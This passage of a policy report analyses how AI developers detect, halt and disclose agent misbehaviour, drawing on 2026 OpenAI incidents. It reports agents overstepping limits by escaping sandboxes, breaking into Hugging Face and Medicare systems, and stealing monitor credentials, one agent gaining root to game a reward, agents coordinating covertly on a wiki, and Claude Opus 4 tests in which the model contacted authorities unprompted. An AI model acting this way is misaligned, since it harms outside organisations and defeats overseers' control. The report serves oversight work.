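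Some of the harm happened in less than 30 minutes. At 04:38 on 11 July, a Hugging Face server first disclosed confidential settings to an agent. Within 26 minutes, by 05:04, working Hugging Face credentials were on the message board for other agents to use. A notice that took the full 30 minutes would have arrived too late to prevent that, and pausing only the first agent would not have taken the credentials back. To prevent such harm, monitors have to catch the earlier escape from the sandbox, or the company has to make the escape impossible.

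The rule would have helped more on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03, so a pause would have been due by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43. But that alert came from a security tool, and the report describes the 30-minute rule in connection with monitors that read the models' reasoning. OpenAI should apply the same limit to alerts from both sources.

### The measures in place and the September escape

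OpenAI has put much of the monitoring in place. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reported on 30 October that the monitoring covered every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. By 18 November it also covered all internal deployments that use tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

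An alert now passes through several automated checks before it reaches a person. One AI model reviews the agent's recent reasoning and actions, and if it finds something suspicious, a second investigates the whole history. On sensitive work, another check compares the transcript with network records. These checks should spare responders some false alarms, but they must all finish within the time limit.

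OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the recorded events of July. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI believes responders would have had time to intervene. Diario TI points out that the company ran this test itself and that nobody has published an independent validation.

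It is also unclear from the figures which escape the monitors caught. According to the technical report, agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, about 76 hours before Hugging Face's server first disclosed its settings. A lead of just over 30 hours would fit a second escape, late on 9 July, much better. If the monitors caught that one, the replay either left out the earlier access or did not produce an alert about it.

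On 20 September, a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. That is well within the limits and a clear improvement on July, but it is only one escape, and one that the monitors caught. The published accounts give the time of the review but not when the run stopped.

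OpenAI's proposed training guidelines, published nine days later, go further than the August plan. They recommend a system that pages an on-call person and automatically pauses the affected run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a tool that could carry out such a pause. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that every research job has an identification number, and that the software running the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. Once a job is ordered to stop, it stops receiving output from the model within 35 seconds. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, a monitor can give the order without waiting for a person.

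If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests. This prevents an agent from escaping control by disabling the service, but a technical fault could also halt harmless research across the company.

The 35 seconds begin only when someone or something orders the stop. On 19 July, five and a half hours passed before responders began stopping the runs, and that delay would have mattered far more than the 35 seconds. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that a job's other software may keep running after the model stops. Programs an agent has started or accounts it has created could therefore remain. In July, responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts made by agents. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room to stop a job, or how many of those stops followed false alerts.

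The changes to decision rights are harder to verify. Agent workloads in research now need an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run, and models need a safety review before they move to the next stage of development. These rules govern permission to start, but they do not show who can overrule an on-call responder or who has to agree before a paused run resumes.

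That authority is important because a broad stop can set a company back. After the September escape, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. It had already paused some training for two weeks in the summer, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes as the first time the company had paused aspects of development over safety concerns. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says that suspending its most advanced work put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it made such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. A stop would directly affect someone responsible for a release date, so that person should not decide whether an alert is false.

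## When regulators, affected outsiders and the public should be told

After stopping an agent, a company still has to decide which outsiders to tell. In the payroll case, the security desk needs an alert within minutes because it can pause the run. A data protection authority can't do that, and the company needs hours or days to find out even part of what the authority will want to know. The company should notify outsiders after a first check, but it doesn't have to wait for a complete investigation.

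Mistakes in outside notices also do more harm. A reviewer can dismiss a false alert in 15 minutes, but a false notice to a government agency may occupy its security staff for days. On the other hand, the people deciding whether to send a notice usually work for the company it will embarrass, which is one reason legislators have set triggers and deadlines.

### Duties to keep logs, oversee and report

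The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to log events automatically (Article 12). Deployers must monitor these systems, keep any logs they control for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority (Article 26). Those people must be able to interrupt the system (Article 14). The Act does not require audit alerts, but deployers would struggle to meet their reporting duties without something similar.

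Keeping logs for six months may not be enough. In October 2026 OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests from as far back as November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). A company that deleted its logs after six months would have had no logs from before April.

The main reporting duties are:

| Rule | Who tells whom | Trigger | Deadline | Applies from |
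|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system tells the provider, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority | Serious incident | Immediately after identifying it | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system tells the market surveillance authority | Serious incident | At most 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | In practice, the same dates |
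| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk tells the EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Serious incident | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| EU general-purpose AI code of practice | Signatory tells the same bodies | Serious incident involving its model | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | With Article 55 |
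| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer tells the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developer tells a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Safety incident | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| EU data protection regulation (GDPR), Article 33 | Organisation responsible for the data tells the data protection authority | Personal-data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | 25 May 2018 |
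| GDPR, Article 34 | The same organisation tells the people affected | Breach likely to put them at high risk | Without undue delay | 25 May 2018 |

Under the Act, a "provider" is whoever develops a system or model and puts it on the market. Article 26 also applies before an incident has occurred. A deployer with reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use of the system.

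The 2026 Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, postponed some rules for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July, The National Law Review reported that month. The rules for listed uses such as recruitment moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Article 73 is in a different chapter, which kept its original date. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk were postponed, so the duty seems to have no practical effect until those rules apply. The duties on general-purpose models kept their dates.

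### When the clock starts

These deadlines run from when an organisation becomes aware of an incident or discovers it, which happens well before it is certain. A monitor's alert alone does not start them. The European Data Protection Board's GDPR guidance treats an organisation as aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report as soon as it has established a link between its system and the harm, or the reasonable likelihood of one. Both laws accept an incomplete first report.

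The wording of New York's rule affects when the 72-hour deadline starts to run. In the version the legislature passed in 2025, the 72 hours began when a developer learned of an incident, or of facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one had occurred. When the governor announced the final agreement with legislators, she described the period as 72 hours from determining that an incident had occurred. Weeks could pass between a developer having grounds for a reasonable belief and making a determination, so it should check the amended text before writing its procedures.

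Suppose the payroll alert reaches the security desk at 10:00 on Monday. At 10:40 the reviewer confirms from the file server that the agent opened the backup copy and sent thirty managers a budget containing the salaries. The company is now aware of a breach, and if the breach could put employees at risk, the company should report it to the authority by 10:40 on Thursday. If the agent opened the file but nobody received the data, the company might reasonably decide that a risk is unlikely, but it must still document the breach.

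If the reviewer leaves the alert unopened until Friday, the company can't safely claim that the reporting period started on Friday. Under the Board's guidance, organisations should have measures to detect breaches and should investigate a possible breach promptly. A useful record would show when the alert arrived, when someone opened it, and when the evidence became strong enough for a report.

### What the triggers leave out

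The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. California's list is narrower and includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic here if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

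An agent can break into another organisation's website without meeting any of these conditions. Its model may also fall outside the AI Act, which excludes general-purpose models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in tests of unreleased models.

Data protection law has a different gap, because it places the duty to report on the organisation responsible for the data, which may not know that anyone has broken in. The agent's developer may have the only record of the intrusion, and the breach rules may not require it to tell the victim. On the facts made public so far, the Medicare and wiki cases probably triggered none of the duties in the table.

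### Australia's Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into the non-public part of Medicare's statistics portal. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces the company's account, in which the agent ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached any patient's records.

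The portal belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Emails and text messages tabled in parliament show where the delays occurred. The dates below are in Australian time and come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Period | Length | What happened |
|---|---:|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI's security team had the incident on record by the end of this period, after a review of past runs |
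| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI knew but did not tell the Australian government |
| 10 to 11 September | 35½ hours | OpenAI's email sat in an inbox for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 to 15 September | 4 days | Services Australia assessed the report and confirmed the vulnerability |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | The news took this long to reach the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security and AI safety bodies |

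Each delay calls for a different remedy. A live monitor might have removed most of the first 54 days, since trying another route after a refusal is a recognisable pattern. A duty to notify within 72 hours of discovery would have brought the email forward by at least 26 days. Neither would have shortened the delay caused by staff checking the inbox only once a day. To avoid that delay, the sender could have telephoned, and the agency could have given developers an address that someone watches at all hours.

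The first notice was also wrong about credentials. The email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed any, but OpenAI's statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A security team that relied on the email might have left working passwords in place. When an early notice reports no evidence of access, it should therefore state whether the investigation is finished and, if it isn't, advise the recipient to change the passwords anyway.

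OpenAI's review found activity at three other Australian public bodies. Such events can be hard to classify. At the Victorian health department, agents used an exposed access key to retrieve survey statistics, and OpenAI could not tell whether outsiders were meant to have access. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried and failed to get past access controls, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public. The failed attempts would justify an internal alert, and a short notice to the institute would also be reasonable so that it could check whether its controls had worked.

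OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times reports that he promised immediate notice with regular updates and said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

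### The German wiki

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language programming wiki and used it as a message board to exchange information, including ways of escaping from sandboxes. A moderator began deleting their pages in alphabetical order, and one agent made a backup whose name began with "ZZZ", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

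The public learned of this in September through outside researchers and a Reuters report. OpenAI officials had known about the wiki but decided not to disclose it. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, the company said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

Both reasons are weak grounds for telling nobody. Anyone may edit a wiki, so the agents may not have broken into anything, but a moderator was cleaning up after them without knowing who was responsible or how to stop it. OpenAI could have told the site's operator without publishing anything. The repetition is also informative, because the agents behind the Hugging Face attack left each other messages too, and a second message board in a different place suggests a tendency of the models more than a fault in one piece of software.

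The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU code, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that the wiki incident doesn't fit cleanly into either category. A reporting rule based on conduct would have covered it, such as one requiring notice whenever an agent alters another organisation's site without permission and someone has to clean up the changes.

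### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI published the promised framework on 16 September, with six reports of unexpected behaviour. Any employee may flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

| Track | Cases | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Little further investigation needed | 6 business days |
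| Minor investigation | Some technical review needed | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex cases, including those where outsiders may need notice | None |

The targets are short for an industry that often reports such behaviour months later. The framework is also meant to get reports out before OpenAI can fully explain what a model did. In one of the first six cases, from October 2025, a model could not find a source for a claim, so it uploaded a file to the internet and tried to cite it. The report reached the public about eleven months later, and an outside investigation would hardly have been necessary.

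The slow track's weakness is that it sets no deadline for the cases with the most serious consequences for outsiders. OpenAI told reporters that the Hugging Face attack would have gone on this track. Such cases do take longer to investigate, which justifies delaying the full report but not the first notice. OpenAI could set one deadline for telling affected organisations and a later one for the public account.

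The framework is voluntary, and the company that would suffer from a disclosure decides whether to make it. OpenAI presents the document as a first step towards common standards. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI is also working on proposals for reporting safety, security and misalignment incidents to the United States government.

### Notices to more than 100 organisations

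By 26 September, OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity". According to TechSpot, the company also sends a notice when it can't establish whether the information an agent reached was supposed to be public, so its agents had not necessarily broken into all of these organisations.

According to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*, OpenAI notifies an organisation if a model may have bypassed the organisation's security controls or made its service less available, or if misaligned behaviour harmed its site in some other way. The last criterion covers what OpenAI calls "agent spam", such as posts on a public wiki. These criteria are much broader than the legal triggers, and the wiki would now qualify for notification.

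The notices came from a search of about 50 petabytes of records. AI systems pick out possible cases and human investigators examine the evidence. The work uses roughly 7,000 specialised processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. Because the search takes place months after the violations, it cannot stop them. The company expects to send more notices as the review continues.

OpenAI generally doesn't name the organisations it notifies and leaves them to decide whether to go public. This protects an organisation that has not yet repaired a weakness, but it can leave other people uninformed. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over at least 80 incidents. According to Inc. Russia (2026), the complaint alleges that some of the intrusions reached employees' personal data and that most had never become public. OpenAI rejects the accusation that it systematically neglects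 safety. If personal data was reached, the organisations that hold it may have had their own duty to tell those employees, with a deadline that began to run only when OpenAI's notice arrived.

### How long disclosure takes

Manifold Security, which sells security for AI agents, has compiled 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents caused harm their operators did not intend. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026). Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% identified the exact model and version.

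The count omits incidents that companies have kept secret or will disclose later. An incident from August 2026 could appear in a list compiled on 30 October if it became public after 40 days, but not if it takes 200. Both omissions make the median delay shorter than it would be for all incidents. Publicly reported cases may be unusually dramatic, which could shorten or lengthen the delay. Manifold also has a commercial interest in the subject.

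The 70 days include both the time taken to discover an incident and the time taken to disclose it. A company that detected a violation on day 69 and published the next day would look the same as one that knew on day 1 and waited. The tabled documents let us separate the two periods for the Medicare portal. A reporting law should require companies to state when they discovered an incident and when they disclosed it, so that regulators can tell whether a delay calls for better monitors or an enforceable disclosure deadline.

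### Live alert feeds to regulators

A regulator could receive a company's alerts as they happen instead of waiting for reports. The main attraction is independence, since nobody at the company could withhold an alert for 29 days. The regulator could also notice patterns across companies that no single company would see. This would address much of Gardhouse and colleagues' criticism that regulators oversee agents only intermittently.

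The number of alerts is the obvious difficulty. If 100 companies each had 18,000 agent runs a day at the loose setting described earlier, the regulator would receive about 3,870 alerts a day, 93% of them false. If each alert took 15 minutes to review, the regulator would need about 138 reviewers working seven hours a day. The strict setting would require about 19 reviewers, but it would miss 40% of violations, compared with 10% at the loose setting.

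Confidentiality is another obstacle. The evidence behind an alert may include salaries, medical records or a client's legal papers, and a central store of it would attract attackers. Sending only a category and a severity grade would avoid this, but the regulator would know too little to tell a real violation from a false alarm.

A feed could also discourage companies from looking for violations. If every alert goes directly to an authority that can impose fines, a company has a reason to raise its alert thresholds or monitor fewer runs. A duty to report within a set time of discovering a violation creates a similar incentive, because the deadline never starts if the company doesn't discover it. In both cases, the law needs to require monitoring separately, and inspectors need to examine some runs that raised no alert.

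For most violations, reporting above a threshold seems better, but a short list of events could go to the regulator automatically within a day, marked as unconfirmed. The list might include an agent entering another organisation's systems without authorisation, escaping from a sandbox to the internet, or disabling a monitor. The Medicare case would have qualified. These events should be rare enough for a small team to read every notice, though the regulator would need staff on duty to receive them.

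Outside evaluators can provide some independent oversight without a feed of alerts. In November, OpenAI agreed to give four organisations access to internal resources that can include its monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR, one of the four, will assess monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo Research, another of the four, may study only models and periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons. Evaluators also cannot compel a company to act, as a regulator can.

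### Prompt notice to victims

Often only the affected organisation can take steps such as replacing a password or closing the route that an agent used. Services Australia confirmed its vulnerability 88 days after the agent exploited it. During that time, anyone else who found the weakness could presumably have used it too.

The cost rule for alerts also applies to notices. If checking a notice costs the recipient $5,000 and a timely warning would avert $100,000 of harm, the notice is worthwhile when the chance of a real intrusion is above 5%. A developer should therefore notify a possible victim on much weaker evidence than a public accusation or a regulator's finding would require. But it should not pass on every raw alert. At 7% precision, a hospital that received fourteen notices would find about one real intrusion, and its staff might soon stop reading them.

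A first notice should give the time of the activity, the systems and accounts involved, what the agent did, what the developer has not yet checked, and a person to call. If nobody acknowledges the notice within a few hours, the developer should try another channel. The developer should also keep the relevant logs so that the recipient can investigate.

Telling the public at the same time could reveal a weakness that the victim has not yet repaired. Jack Nelson, the chief information security officer at the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew that protecting customers may mean contacting a product's users before going public. The Australian documents show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready, which is a less admirable reason for delay. A developer and a victim can agree on a disclosure date, but they should also agree on a limit that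 neither can extend indefinitely.

Telling the public immediately makes sense when the people who need to protect themselves can't be identified, for example if an agent has published malicious software that strangers may have installed. In other cases, the public can wait for a fuller account, but should still get one because other developers may be running agents with the same fault.

### Agents that contact authorities themselves

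An agent might also send the notice itself. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that, in tests, the model sometimes locked users out of systems or emailed the media and law enforcement when it had evidence of serious wrongdoing, access to a computer's command line and an instruction to take initiative. In one example, it reported apparently falsified clinical trial data to American regulators. Anthropic warned that this behaviour could misfire if the agent had incomplete or misleading information.

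The argument for letting an agent alert outsiders is that a company's leaders may be the wrongdoers, as in the earlier example of a break-in at a competitor. In that case, everyone inside the company who receives the alert may be unwilling or afraid to act, and the developer may see too little to step in, even though the agent has the evidence.

An agent often lacks the context to interpret what it finds. If it comes across alarming figures in a folder, it can't easily tell whether they are fraudulent, a draft or part of a training exercise. With 18,000 runs a day, an agent that wrongly accused someone in 1 of every 10,000 runs would send almost two false reports a day, possibly with confidential files attached. An attacker could also plant false evidence to get the agent to send real documents out of the company.

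Developers' published policies currently oppose AI models reporting violations to outsiders on their own initiative. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, lists whistleblowing and vigilantism among the goals a model must not adopt on its own. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could be justified in principle once other options have run out. But it tells Claude to rule this out in practice, because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes could be serious, and society has no arrangements for receiving such reports.

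A company can give its agents a safer way to raise concerns by naming a recipient outside the usual chain of command, such as the board's audit committee or an external ombudsman. The agent would send a short description and the location of the evidence, without attaching files, and a person would decide whether to contact an authority. California's SB 53 legally protects certain employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers, so a person who takes up the agent's concern may have some protection too. If an agent writes to a regulator or a newspaper without permission, the monitor should send an alert to someone the message does not accuse.

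## How to test whether an alert system works

When the security desk sees an empty alert queue, the company's agents may be well behaved, but the monitor may also have missed violations or raised alerts that nobody received.

An empty alert queue is stronger evidence of a fault when the company expects more alerts. With 18,000 runs a day, the strict setting described earlier produces about 5.4 alerts a day, most of them false. If alerts arrive independently, a day without one should happen about once in 220 days, so a silent day probably means that something has broken. With the same monitor, a company with 50 runs a day would expect an alert about once every 67 days. Almost two-thirds of its months would be silent even if everything worked, so a silent month is only weak evidence of a fault.

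### A test for each stage

| Stage | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Recording and detection | Plant a harmless violation | No alert |
| Monitor in operation | Pass a regular signal through it | The signal stops |
| Delivery | Send a test alert by every route | Nobody acknowledges it |
| Response | Hold an unannounced drill | The run continues past the time limit |
| Past detection | Re-examine old runs with a better monitor | Violations that produced no alert |

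A tester could plant a violation of the payroll rule by putting a file of invented salaries in an unlocked folder and having a scripted agent open it after a refusal. This exposes no real salaries, but the file server still has to record the access and the monitor has to recognise it. Feeding the monitor an invented record is easier, but it wouldn't show whether the file server had stopped logging. The file's name shouldn't contain the word "test", because an AI monitor might then treat the access as harmless.

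OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident includes plans for "deception-based tripwires" and automated probers that regularly test the company's controls. A tripwire is typically a fake target, such as a password that no legitimate task needs, so it can also catch real violations.

Someone outside the review team should keep a list of the planted cases, so that the company doesn't notify a regulator about a test that used invented salaries. Reviewers should treat every alert as real until that person tells them otherwise. Testing makes the system worse if reviewers start to assume that strange alerts are tests.

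For the regular signal, the monitor could send a message every five minutes to a separate machine, which raises an alert if two in a row fail to arrive. The signal should depend on passing an invented violation containing a random code through the monitor and checking that the code appears in the output. A message confirming only that the program is running would not show whether it is receiving records. The code also makes the signal harder for an agent to fake, which matters because the agents that attacked OpenAI's systems in July obtained credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors.

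Delivery tests should include the backup reviewer and any outside address the company might need to contact, and some should run at night and on weekends. A test message to the Australian government inbox that received OpenAI's notice could have shown that staff checked it only once a day.

A drill starts with a planted alert and ends when the reviewers pause a test run. Some drills should include an obstacle, such as a reviewer who doesn't answer or a researcher who insists the activity is part of an approved evaluation. If managers punish people for failing, staff will probably start warning each other about drills.

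Drills also take reviewers' time. At 15 minutes each, 100 planted alerts would take 25 hours, so most tests should check only the monitor's output. Drills could make reviewers more or less attentive. One drill a day under the strict setting would raise the share of alerts worth answering from 33% to 44% if reviewers consider drills worthwhile, but lower it to 28% if they consider them false alarms.

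Re-examining old runs can uncover violations that nobody thought to plant. After the July attack, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning and actions in millions of past runs. In one training task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular update time but had no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser had root privileges, used them to take full control of the machine, and changed the time, for which it received a reward. OpenAI also found that this kind of probing became more common over the course of one training run, a trend that no single alert would have revealed. Such reviews are possible only if the company has kept its records, and the monitor used for the review may miss some of the same violations as the original one.

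### What a clean result proves

Suppose a monitor catches all 100 planted violations. If its true miss rate is *m* and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* tests without a miss is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate reasonably compatible with the result:

$$m_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the monitor misses nothing in 100 tests, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3%. A single miss would raise the bound to about 4.7%. To lower it to 1%, the company would need 299 tests without a miss, and it would have to start again after any substantial change to the monitor.

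The tests also have to be independent. If the 100 tests are 20 rewordings of each of five scenarios, and the monitor treats every rewording alike, the company has in effect run only five tests, and the upper bound is 45%.

Even a good result applies only to violations like those planted. If a monitor misses 3% of that kind and half of all other kinds, and the other kinds make up a fifth of real violations, its overall miss rate would be about 12%. OpenAI acknowledges that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use, and it found unwanted behaviour by its long-running model that its earlier evaluations had not captured. Each new round of tests should therefore draw on violations found in real runs.

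A random sample of runs that raised no alert avoids this problem because it can contain any kind of violation, but a sample small enough to review is very unlikely to contain one. Under the loose setting, the company misses 0.3 violations a day among 18,000 runs, or 1 in 60,000. A random sample of 500 runs has only a 0.8% chance of including one, and reading it would take 125 hours at 15 minutes a run. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, reviewers would have to read about 180,000 runs, or ten days' worth.

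Even if the 500 sampled runs contain no missed violations, the same formula shows that the monitor could still be missing violations in up to 0.6% of runs, or about 108 a day. Random samples of this size can reveal a monitor that has failed badly, but they can't confirm that a good one is working well.

The company should therefore mainly review the runs most likely to contain missed violations, such as those that scored just below the threshold or continued after a refusal. Suppose a filter that uses little compute selects 180 runs a day, and these contain half of the missed violations. A sample of 500 runs from this group has about a 34% chance of including one. The company still needs a small random sample of the other runs, because the filter may miss the same violations as the monitor. If reviewers read one in every 1,000 of those runs, finding one missed violation would suggest there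 are about 1,000 among them, although an estimate based on one case is very rough.

Evaluators can also use two monitors to estimate how many violations both have missed, with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one monitor finds 20 real violations, the other finds 15, and 12 of these are the same. The second monitor found 12 of the first one's 20, so its recall is about 60%. Its 15 violations are therefore about 60% of the total, which makes the total about 25. Together the monitors found 23, so about 2 remain undiscovered. The estimate assumes that the monitors make independent errors. If they overlook the same violations, as two similar AI models might, the true number will be higher.

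### Measures and how people can game them

Five measures cover most of what a company needs to track:

| Measure | How to game it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on planted cases | Plant obvious violations, or tune the monitor to recognise the tests | A separate team writes new cases each time |
| Precision after review | Label doubtful alerts as real, or alert only on certain cases | A second reviewer judges a sample without seeing the first decision |
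| Time to acknowledgement | Click "acknowledge" without reading | Also record the time of the decision |
| Time to containment | Start the clock late, or leave out unresolved cases | Start at the agent's action and count every case |
| Share of alerts closed without a recorded reason | Paste the same reason into every alert | Check a sample of reasons against the evidence |

Both times should appear as a median and a 95th percentile, because a good median can hide a few alerts that waited all night.

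A reviewer who closes every alert within a minute as "authorised activity" would do well on several of these measures. Acknowledgement would be fast, every alert would have a reason, and there would be no containment times to report because the reviewer had judged no alert to be real. Precision would fall to zero, but managers might blame the monitor and raise the threshold. The company would then miss even more violations.

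Planted cases would expose this reviewer if the company measures recall at the end of the review. If the monitor catches 95 of 100 planted violations but reviewers recognise only 60 of those, the system's recall is 60%. Small companies also need planted cases because, with 50 runs a day, the strict setting would produce a true alert about once every 200 days, too rarely to measure precision or response times.

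### Would auto-review have caught the Hugging Face attack?

OpenAI replayed the July attack through its new monitors and also ran auto-review, a feature of its coding agent Codex, on some of the recorded runs. When the agent makes a tool call that needs elevated permissions, a second AI model reviews the call first. If the call is risky, the system blocks it or asks the user to confirm it. The agents in the July attack ran without auto-review.

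In experiments OpenAI calls preliminary, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. If it had a 60% chance of catching each dangerous action, independently of the others, it would almost certainly flag at least one in a run that contained ten. But the first dangerous action would still go through in 40% of runs, so the result is more encouraging for detection than for prevention. OpenAI doesn't say how many runs it tested, how it chose them or how early the first flag came.

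It also gives no false-positive rate. This omission is serious in a hacking evaluation because the agents were assigned to exploit software flaws. A monitor that flagged everything they did would catch every dangerous action but could not distinguish an attack on Hugging Face from the work OpenAI had requested. OpenAI's claim that its production safeguards against dangerous cyber tasks would have flagged the agents' output has the same problem. Those safeguards would presumably have flagged the legitimate evaluation too, which is why OpenAI had switched them off.

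Hindsight inflates results like these. OpenAI tested runs it already knew had gone wrong, and whoever labelled the dangerous actions probably knew what they had led to. Developers can also improve a monitor after studying the incident. OpenAI says hindsight improved its recall in the broader review of past runs, but doesn't say whether it changed auto-review before the replay.

A recording also can't show how an agent would have reacted to being blocked. These agents were unusually persistent, and some would have tried another route, but others might have given up early, so a replay could overstate or understate the benefit. Auto-review might also have missed the start of the problem, because the agents built their first message board with credentials OpenAI had given them, and writing a note there may not have required elevated permissions. Finally, a flag prevents nothing if staff let the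 run continue, as they did on 27 June.

A fairer test would fix the monitor and its threshold in advance, then mix runs from the incident with harmless runs of the same evaluation. Someone outside the monitoring team would hold the labels. OpenAI could also run new agents in a sealed copy of the environment, turn on auto-review for half of them, and see how those agents respond when it blocks them. It has already tested a different safeguard with live runs. In preliminary experiments, agents with Codex's production instructions and software compromised out-of-scope infrastructure less than 1% as often as agents with the lighter instructions used in research.

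### Who should check

In a company that uses agents, internal auditors are well placed to run regular drills because they can see confidential records and know which systems matter. They should report to the board's audit committee so that they are independent of the security desk, though they still work for the company. An outside auditor has less to lose from an embarrassing finding but usually sees the system for only a short period each year.

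The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes further than any other law in requiring an outside check. The law firm Skadden, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. From 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, and must assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it.

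The Act requires each developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents and manages the risk of a model getting around oversight. The Act doesn't mention alerts, but an auditor could examine an alert system that forms part of the framework. An auditor can fail a developer much more easily for breaking a promise to page staff within 30 minutes than for breaking a promise of "appropriate monitoring". The framework is limited to catastrophic risk, so the payroll case and probably the Medicare intrusion would fall outside it. Companies that only use agents have no audit duty under the Act.

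Read literally, the Act does not require the auditor to check whether the developer reported incidents on time. The audit provision refers to "the requirements of this Section", and the duty to report incidents within 72 hours is in a different section. Skadden describes the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the Act's obligations.

The commitments developers made in 2026 are voluntary, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* emphasises. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Both companies also signed the White House accord. According to ITPro, OpenAI agreed under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. An alert system is arguably one of those controls, but the commitment is too general to guarantee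 that anyone will test it.

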